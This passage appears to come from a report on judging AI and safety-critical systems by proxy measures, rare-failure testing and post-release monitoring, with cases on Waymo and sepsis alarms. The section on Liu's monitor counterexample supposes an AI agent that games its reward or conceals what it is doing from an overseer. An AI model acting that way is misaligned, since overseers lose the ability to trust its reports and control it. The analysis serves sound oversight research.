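which means that once the principal knows x, the chance of any particular y is the same whatever the agent did. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb put it more briefly: a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio.

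Holmström's insurance example shows how the principle can exclude a figure that looks important. A householder can make a burglary less likely by locking the doors, but can't affect how much a burglar takes. Under the best policy, the householder therefore pays a fixed amount after any burglary and the insurer covers the rest. Something similar could apply to software. If a vendor's care affects how often its product fails, but not how many customers are using it at the time, the number of failures is evidence of the vendor's care and the number of people affected adds nothing to that evidence. The number affected may well matter more to the buyer, but it measures harm and would be a poor proxy for the vendor's care.

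A signal can also be useful because it shows whether luck affected the result. Holmström imagined a repairman whose machine may break down because of a part he doesn't maintain. Knowing which part failed helps us judge his work more fairly. Similarly, a bank whose fraud detector suddenly misses more fraud can compare it with other banks' detectors. If they all got worse in the same week, criminals have probably found a new method, and the vendor may not have been careless.

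Holmström showed that any informative signal, even a very noisy one, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use, because the contract can give it a small enough weight. He cautioned that the proof doesn't show how large this value is, and that it is sometimes negligible. If the parties can only use simple contracts, an informative signal may not improve them at all. The result therefore doesn't justify monitoring everything. Holmström also described cheaper schemes, such as investigating only after a bad outcome or at random. These raise questions about inspection rates and fines, which belong with the design of penalties.

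### When the measure covers only part of the job

The agent in the 1979 model does one kind of work, but most real jobs involve several, and some are easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters of the policy expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper shows that the opponents could be right even if teachers respond strongly to money and the tests measure basic skills well. When activities compete for the same person's attention, rewarding one draws attention away from the others, so the best contract may be a fixed wage.

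George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two features, risk and distortion. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion is the gap between what the measure rewards and what the principal values.

Let a developer put effort u into making a product useful and effort s into making it safe. The buyer values both equally, but can measure only usefulness, and measures it perfectly:

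- true value = u + s, with weights (1, 1)
- measured performance = u, with weights (1, 0)
- cost of effort = ½(u² + s²)

If the two sides could agree on effort directly, they would choose u = 1 and s = 1. The value would be 2 and the cost 1, for a net gain of 1. Instead, the buyer pays a reward b for each unit of measured performance. The developer chooses its effort to maximise b·u − ½(u² + s²), which gives u = b and s = 0. The net gain is then b − ½b², which peaks at ½ when b = 1. So the best reward on this measure yields half of the attainable net gain and no safety effort. A larger reward lowers the net gain, which falls to zero at b = 2 because the cost of the developer's effort on usefulness then equals the value it produces.

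The fraction ½ comes from the angle θ between the weights in the measure and the weights in the true value. With costs of this form and no noise, the best reward on a measure yields a share of the attainable value equal to cos²θ. Here the measure's weights are (1, 0) and the true weights are (1, 1), so θ is 45 degrees and the share is ½. If the buyer found a measure that gave safety half the weight it deserves, (1, ½), the share would rise to 90%. In this model, then, even a crude measure of the neglected task can recover most of the loss. This assumes that developers can't raise the crude measure by some other route.

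People can often manipulate the measure used to judge them. Holmström's lecture considers a measure that real work and manipulation raise equally, although only the work has value. The weights are (1, 0) for true value and (1, 1) for the measure, so the angle between them is again 45 degrees and half the attainable value is lost. The best reward is also only half as strong, because any increase also rewards more manipulation. His main real-world example is Wells Fargo, which judged its branch managers daily on how many products they sold. Some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where test results affected how the authorities treated schools, investigators found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. These cases show that people will manipulate a measure under pressure,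 but not how often.

In the two-task example, the developer has no reason to do safety work, so a reward for usefulness doesn't reduce it. Holmström and Milgrom's version is probably more realistic. Suppose a developer has a limited number of engineers and would do some safety work without a reward, out of professional pride or fear of scandal. A reward for usefulness then moves engineers off safety. The buyer can respond by rewarding safety, if it can be measured, or by weakening the reward for usefulness so that the developer loses less income by doing safety work. Holmström and Milgrom also found that firms should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A company that followed this advice might give safety testing to people whose bonuses don't depend on the launch date.

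The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975: a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The two-task example shows one way this happens. Before anyone pays for usefulness scores, careful developers may do well on both usefulness and safety, so a high score is a fair sign of a safe product. Once buyers pay for the score, every developer chooses u = 1 and s = 0. The score still measures usefulness perfectly, but it no longer separates careful developers from careless ones or indicates a safe product. Strathern's wording is a little too strong, because a measure with weights (1, 1) would remain a good measure in this model however much buyers paid for it.

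These models describe developers better than they describe AI systems, because developers respond to money and buyers can change what they pay for. Training an AI system also rewards measured performance, but it changes the system itself, whereas a contract leaves the agent's preferences as they were. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the principal-agent framework useful for identifying problems with AI agents, such as agents knowing things their users don't. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

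### Choosing between two monitors

Holmström's principle explains when to add a signal, but an organisation may have to choose between two sources of information instead. The statistician David Blackwell worked out around 1950 when one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Take two monitors, P and Q, and let P_i(x) be the chance that P gives report x when the true state is i. P dominates Q if there is a fixed rule K for scrambling reports such that

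Q_i(y) = Σ P_i(x) × K(x, y), summed over x, for every state i

K(x, y) is the probability of turning report x into report y. It can't depend on the true state, so whoever does the scrambling needs to know only the report. Anyone who has P can then imitate Q by scrambling P's reports, and can copy any decision that someone with Q would make. Blackwell also proved the converse: if P is at least as good as Q for every decision, such a rule must exist.

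Test A, from the first example, has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Scrambling its results by ignoring a third of its flags at random would lower those rates to 40% and 3.3%, so nobody has a reason to prefer a test with those rates to A. Test B also catches 40%, but its false alarm rate is 3%. No scrambling of A will produce B, because ignoring enough of A's flags to bring the false alarm rate down to 3% leaves a catch rate of only 36%. No scrambling of B will produce A either. Which test is better therefore depends on the decision. If catching a faulty model counts as 1 and a false alarm counts as −1, then over the 1,000 models A scores 60 − 45 = 15 and B scores 40 − 27 = 13. If a false alarm counts as −1.2, A scores 6 and B scores 7.6.

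A full record dominates any summary computed from it. A hospital that keeps every alarm with its time and outcome can work out the monthly catch rate, but it can't reconstruct the alarms from the catch rate. This is a good reason to keep detailed logs, although Blackwell's ordering ignores the cost of storing them, the patients' privacy and the time needed to read them. The ordering also connects to Holmström's result. Course slides from Duke University (2025) explain that a second signal can never hurt a decision-maker, who is free to ignore it, and that it strictly helps when the first signal doesn't dominate it.

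*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026), a September preprint, shows that even with repeated monitoring, such close calls may not disappear and the sharper monitor may not eventually be better for every purpose. In Liu's counterexample, an AI agent may be following its instructions honestly or deviating in one of two ways, for example by gaming its reward or by concealing what it is doing. Each monitor gives one of two reports, one of which is labeled an alert in the table.

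| What the agent is doing | Chance of an alert from monitor P | Chance of an alert from monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Working honestly | 50% | 50% |
| Deviating in the first way | 20% | 40% |
| Deviating in the second way | 80% | 73% |

P separates any two of these rows more widely than Q does. But suppose all three kinds of behaviour are equally likely and the overseer only wants to know whether the agent is honest. Under P, the two deviations trigger alerts 50% of the time on average, as often as honest work does, so an alert is no evidence either way. Under Q they average about 57%, so an alert is weak evidence of deviation. Liu gives the overseer 2 points for leaving an honest agent alone, 1 point for restricting a deviating one and nothing otherwise. With a single report, the overseer can average 0.667 points under P and 0.711 under Q.

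Economists had conjectured that, under certain conditions, the sharper monitor would dominate once there were enough independent reports. Liu's pair meets all of those conditions, yet P does not dominate Q for any number of reports. Liu checked the counterexample with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But in the same decision problem, two reports from P are already worth more than two from Q (0.787 points against 0.733). The theorem shows only that, for every number of reports, there is some decision for which Q would be better.

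Liu's application to the deterrence of AI agents is less convincing than the theorem. Liu considers a rule that restricts the agent if a certain report appears at least once in a block of n reports from Q. The chance of restriction is given as 1 − (3/5)ⁿ for one deviation and 1 − (4/15)ⁿ for another. These formulas fit the report that the table calls an alert, although Liu's text names the other one. With three reports, the chances are 78% and 98%. But an honest agent would be restricted 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5% of the time, which Liu's calculation leaves out. The first deviation would therefore make restriction less likely than honest work does, so the rule would encourage it. A penalty deters an action only if the action makes the penalty more likely, just as a test result is evidence of a fault only if the fault makes that result more likely.

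Liu shows that if two audits measure the same underlying quality and differ only in how often random errors flip the result, the less noisy audit dominates for any number of reports. Buyers can then safely choose the more accurate monitor. But when two monitors confuse different kinds of fault with one another, as P and Q do, overall accuracy isn't enough to choose between them.

### Equal scores, different internals

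Even a perfectly accurate monitor can't distinguish between two models that behave identically under the conditions it covers. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google documented how often this happens in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same kind of model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. Fifty image classifiers trained this way had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied far more on pictures the researchers had degraded, for example by making them blocky. Models that detected eye disease also performed differently from one another on images from a type of camera that wasn't in their training data.

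D'Amour and colleagues called the cause underspecification. Many models fit the training data and do equally well on the usual test, and arbitrary details determine which one the developer gets. A model that will work with a new camera is therefore about as likely to get a given test score as one that won't, so the score has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Collecting more test images from the old cameras makes the score more precise but doesn't change that ratio.

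That work predates today's large language models, but researchers have since found similar gaps in other settings. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they adapted it to related physics tasks, it failed to apply Newtonian mechanics and seemed to rely on rules of thumb specific to the original task. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce the same single image, some from an open-ended evolutionary search and others from conventional training. The evolved networks were far more orderly inside. Both experiments show that matching outputs can hide different internals, but because they used small, artificial tasks, they don't show how common this is in commercial systems.

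Two sepsis alarms with the same accuracy, one responding to illness and the other to doctors' suspicion, might serve a hospital equally well as long as its doctors kept ordering tests in the same way. If the hospital began giving every arriving patient a lactate test, a test order would no longer show which patients had worried a doctor, and the second alarm would lose the signal it depended on. The hospital could find this out in advance by running both alarms on patients who had been tested routinely. This trial would be better evidence of what each alarm responds to than another year of ordinary results, because the two kinds of alarm should perform differently on those patients.

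### Conditions for relying on a proxy

Someone deciding whether to trust a performance signal as a proxy for an internal property can check these conditions:

- A system without the property would produce the good result noticeably less often. The tester should have tried the test on systems known to be faulty and published both error rates, since a pass that faulty systems get just as easily leaves a 10% risk at 10%.
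- There is some defensible estimate of how common the fault is. The same pass leaves a 0.4% risk if one model in a hundred is faulty and a 30% risk if half of them are.
- Each additional signal carries information that the existing ones lack. Holmström's principle rules out figures that merely follow from what the buyer already knows, and a second test is worth little if it misses the same faults as the first.
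- The measure gives some weight to everything the buyer values, or the reward attached to it is weak. In the two-task example, a perfect measure of usefulness produced no safety effort at any level of reward.
- The link between proxy and property has held up while people had the present incentives to raise the proxy. Goodhart's law gives reason to distrust a correlation from before anyone was paid for the score.
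- The monitor suits the decision at hand. Unless one source dominates the other in Blackwell's sense, a buyer has to compare them using the actual costs of a missed fault and a false alarm, and has to ask which faults each one confuses with normal behaviour.
- The test conditions include the changes that the system will meet in use, particularly changes that would make a sound system and a faulty one behave differently. D'Amour's fifty classifiers looked interchangeable until somebody degraded the pictures.

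## How much testing shows that a failure is rare?

Even when a tester can see every failure and doesn't need a proxy, she has to work out what she can conclude from seeing none. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice with a fixed probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that fails on average once in 1,000 uses would have no failures in 1,000 trials 37% of the time, so that result is only weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

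### The rule of three

To set a limit, statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that after n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this bound, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

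| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

By the same rule, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials to show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so she needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. These numbers assume that she notices every failure. If her grading software catches only 60% of the bad answers, a clean run puts the 3/n bound only on the failures it can catch, and the bound on all failures becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n.

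### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, in software for aircraft and other machines that can kill people. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose maximum allowed chance of failure was between one in ten million and one in a billion on missions of 1 to 10 hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

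Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and to extrapolate the trend, but they found that this still required far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, and to run the versions side by side. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers on different teams may make the same mistakes, and showing that their versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

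The requirement of one failure in a billion hours also prompted *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which argues that society often demands more reliability than anyone can demonstrate. A short calculation shows how weakly a clean record predicts the future. Someone who starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another s hours without one at t/(t + s). After a year without a failure, they should put the chance of a second such year at 50%.

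Safety standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while another part states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Developers usually supplement the tests with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Developers of neural networks have less of this evidence because nobody wrote down the network's rules, so they depend more on testing.

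### Driving to prove safety

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover it. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Showing that the cars are slightly safer than human drivers would take much longer, because a small difference only becomes clear after many deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

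Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since covered almost that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It covered them mainly by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after release. Waymo says this is still too few miles to judge deaths separately. More common harms can be measured with less driving. People have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets, so a fleet could show that it does better by driving less than a million miles without one.

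| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row compares three Waymo crashes with about 58 expected at the baseline rate. For three observed crashes, the method behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7.75 expected crashes. Even at that bound, Waymo's crash rate would be about 87% below the baseline.

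### Building the human baseline

Waymo bases its human figures on police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. For both human drivers and its own cars, it counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the company look much worse than it is.

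People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury baseline to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the baseline would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it, compared with 82% below the adjusted baseline.

Waymo has an interest in these comparisons. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They used the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of automated vehicles. Until 2025 those reports included contacts too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, so they read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes in their final sample would have been reported, even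 counting the doubtful ones.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo itself found. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies treated unreported crashes differently, but both relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports filed by companies.

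The results for single cities are less stable. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and only Waymo adjusted for neighbourhood. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the result greatly.

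### Objections to the comparison

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected to the heavy data cleaning and to the unequal samples, since the human drivers in the comparison covered about 222 billion miles. The unequal samples are not a serious problem, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 64 Waymo crashes. If chance were the only source of error, the reduction would be somewhere between about 60% and 75%.

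The cleaning deserves more attention because it required judgement. But the researchers would have had to overlook about two reportable crashes for every one they counted to erase the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) provides a partial check. Jang used a language model to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to similar reports. The model classed 26.8% of them as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If the count of 64 crashes rose by the same proportion, Waymo's rate would still be about 60% lower.

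Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right baseline for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces a typical mile of driving, but comparing Waymo with it can't show that Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive taxi driver. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers. A study of insurance claims compared Waymo with people driving recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the gap.

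Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on low-speed streets, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower crashes do less damage, which makes Waymo's results look better. But Waymo drives a lot in dense areas, where crashes are more frequent, and Waymo's own comparison adjusts for this. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day.

Jang found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board, so there was nobody in the car to injure. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars are therefore a good reason to distrust comparisons of average crash severity. They are a weaker objection to Waymo's overall record, because airbags deploy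 whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes are also 82% below the baseline.

Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average driving in the same places, but they are no evidence about its competitors. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but nobody outside those companies can convert the counts into crashes per mile.

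### A favourable case

Few AI products can be tested this way. Crashes are the harm that people want to prevent, so researchers can count the harm itself instead of a proxy. Crashes are also hard to hide, the law requires companies to report them, and decades of police records show how often people crash. A chatbot's bad medical advice, by contrast, may hurt someone who never connects the injury with the chatbot, and nobody knows how often people got equally bad advice before chatbots.

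Even with harms this easy to count, the calculation depends on several assumptions.

The trials have to resemble real use. Waymo's figures come from surface streets in five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow, so they can't show how its cars would do on an icy freeway. Conditions can also change after release, which people who monitor AI call drift.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 questions that are minor variations on 50 basic ones, and the chatbot either handles all the variations of a question or fails on all of them. She has only 50 independent trials, so the bound is 6% instead of 0.3%. Crash statistics for driverless cars have a similar weakness because the whole fleet runs the same software. A fault in how it recognizes a new road sign could cause several crashes in one day, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published margins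 of error.

The system has to stay the same throughout the trials. If a chatbot fails on trial 700 and its developer fixes the fault and runs 300 more trials without a failure, the new version has 300 clean trials, not 1,000, and the bound is 1%. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but a new version starts with no miles of its own. Waymo uses a separate review to decide whether each version is safe to release.

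Finally, random testing can show that a failure will be rare in use only if nobody is trying to cause it. If one input in a million always makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, 30,000 random trials will miss it 97% of the time. Most users would never come across it either. But an attacker who searches for it only has to find it once, and can then use it every day and share it.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone inputs

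The rule of three loses information because it treats each trial as only a pass or a fail. A language model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it on the hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They can repeat the query many times and count the bad answers, or calculate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer.

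Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample rises in a fairly regular way as the sample grows, so they extend the trend to the number of queries expected in real use. They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

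ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be. On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same amount. In this made-up example it multiplies it by 0.7:

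| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that this query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.4 | 9% |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failures. The forecast would still indicate that the riskiest of a million queries might produce a failure about one time in eleven.

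Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

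The method did better at forecasting how common high-risk queries would be when the test sample contained none. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

These tests are encouraging, but in some ways they were easier than real use. In most of them, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different wordings. They also ran a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time. That experiment used 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each, or at least a million answers in total, so although the method needs fewer different queries than ordinary testing, it doesn't always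 need less computing.

The forecast also shares two weaknesses with the rule of three. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated real-world queries from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who change their approach after seeing what the model refuses. Their largest simulated deployments had a few hundred thousand queries, whereas a popular model handles billions a day. They suggest that developers could keep updating the forecast after release, using the queries people send. The sample would then match real use more closely, and a developer might see a risk growing before the first failure.

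## How is performance tracked after release, when correct answers come late or never?

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Andrew Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The alarm missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It went off in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

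The Michigan records came from 2018 and 2019, so the software had probably performed worse there than Epic's figures suggested from the start, rather than declining with age. One likely reason is that it treated an order for antibiotics as a warning sign, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of this first version with accuracies from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

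### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. The old version used fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own range for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were at least as good on average. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

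To compare the four systems, the researchers set each alarm to catch 60% of septic patients:

| Health system | Accuracy | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each case caught within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

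If Michigan had used Emory's trigger score, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest accuracy, but a flag there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients as among Oregon's.

Even the 60% catch rate is generous, because the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes and one high score at any time before the onset of sepsis counts as a catch. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, the catch rate fell to between 22% and 42%.

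A single accuracy figure can hide many false alarms in other fields of medicine too. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes software that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It passed the usual accuracy threshold, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. IHI warns that staff soon learn to ignore such alarms.

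Hospitals eventually learn whether a patient had sepsis, but the alarm can influence the answer. Under the criteria in the four-system study, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs are failing. An alarm may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the patient then counts as a case that the alarm predicted. A patient whom doctors treat early enough, however, may never meet the criteria, and the alarm then counts as false. The researchers found no significant change in how often patients met the criteria after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. They would have preferred to test both versions without alerting staff, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for care.

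### Two kinds of drift

A system's performance can also change after a good start, and Rao and colleagues list detecting this drift as an open problem in monitoring. There are two kinds of drift, and detecting each requires different evidence.

The first is a change in the inputs. During a bad flu season, a hospital may admit many more elderly patients with fevers. A given record still indicates the same risk of sepsis, but more of the records are ones the alarm is likely to get wrong. The second is a change in how inputs relate to correct answers. If the hospital adopts a different written definition of sepsis, a patient may now count as septic when she didn't before, even though her record is the same.

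If x is a patient's record and y is whether the patient has sepsis, then P(x) describes the mix of records and P(y | x) is the chance of sepsis given a particular record. Either can change. A hospital can detect a change in the mix almost at once by comparing this week's records with last year's. To detect a change in P(y | x), it also needs to know which patients had sepsis.

Many real changes combine the two. Routine lactate testing, for example, would change both how many records contain a test and what a test order indicates about a patient.

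A change in inputs can be harmless. A new maternity ward would change the mix of patients considerably, and the alarm might work better for those patients than for any others. So an alert about inputs is a reason to collect some correct answers, not a measure of performance. Few hospitals have even these alerts. IHI reports that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because no off-the-shelf tool tracks performance continuously. It recommends that they at least set a schedule, decide which figures to report, and choose thresholds at which they will reconsider using the software.

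### Estimating accuracy without answers

Many models attach a confidence to each prediction. A model's confidence is calibrated if, among all the predictions to which it gives 90%, about 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Anyone with calibrated confidences can estimate accuracy without a single correct answer by averaging them. For four predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

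estimated accuracy = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 75%

This method can still work under the first kind of drift. If harder cases arrive and the confidences fall to 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the estimate falls to 67.5%, which will be right as long as the confidences are still calibrated on the new mix.

It fails on the second kind because the model calculates its confidence from the input alone. If the hospital changes its definition of sepsis but the records stay the same, the average confidence stays the same too. The alarm's real accuracy could fall to 50% while the estimate remained at 75%.

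In the lactate example, the estimated accuracy would fall, but by much less than the true accuracy. A crude alarm might flag everyone who has had the test. Out of 1,000 patients, doctors test 100, of whom 90 have sepsis. Of the other 900, 9 have it. The alarm is correct for 90% of the patients it flags and 99% of the rest, so its calibrated confidences average 98%, which is also its true accuracy. Then the hospital begins to test everyone. The alarm flags all 1,000 patients with 90% confidence, so the estimate becomes 90%. But only 99 of them have sepsis, so the true accuracy is about 10%. Someone counting alarms would notice the change on the first day, because the count would rise from 100 to 1,000.

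More elaborate methods have the same limitation. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Saurabh Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that this share matches the true accuracy on older, labelled data. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and other tests. They also proved that no method can work for every kind of drift, so each one depends on assumptions about what has changed. *The Suitability Filter* (Pouget and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether accuracy on new data has dropped by more than a chosen margin. It compares features of the model's outputs on old and new data, and again assumes that only the inputs have changed.

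These estimates are useful in the weeks before the answers arrive. A hospital that learns in April who had sepsis in March can compare its March estimate with the truth. If the two begin to diverge, the relation between records and sepsis has probably changed, and the hospital should stop trusting its current estimate too.

### Correcting an AI judge

Averaging confidences suits a system that picks from a few possible answers, but a chatbot's reply to a medical question may run to several paragraphs. Paying doctors to grade thousands of these replies is expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The judge makes mistakes, but developers can correct for them if they know how often the judge is wrong.

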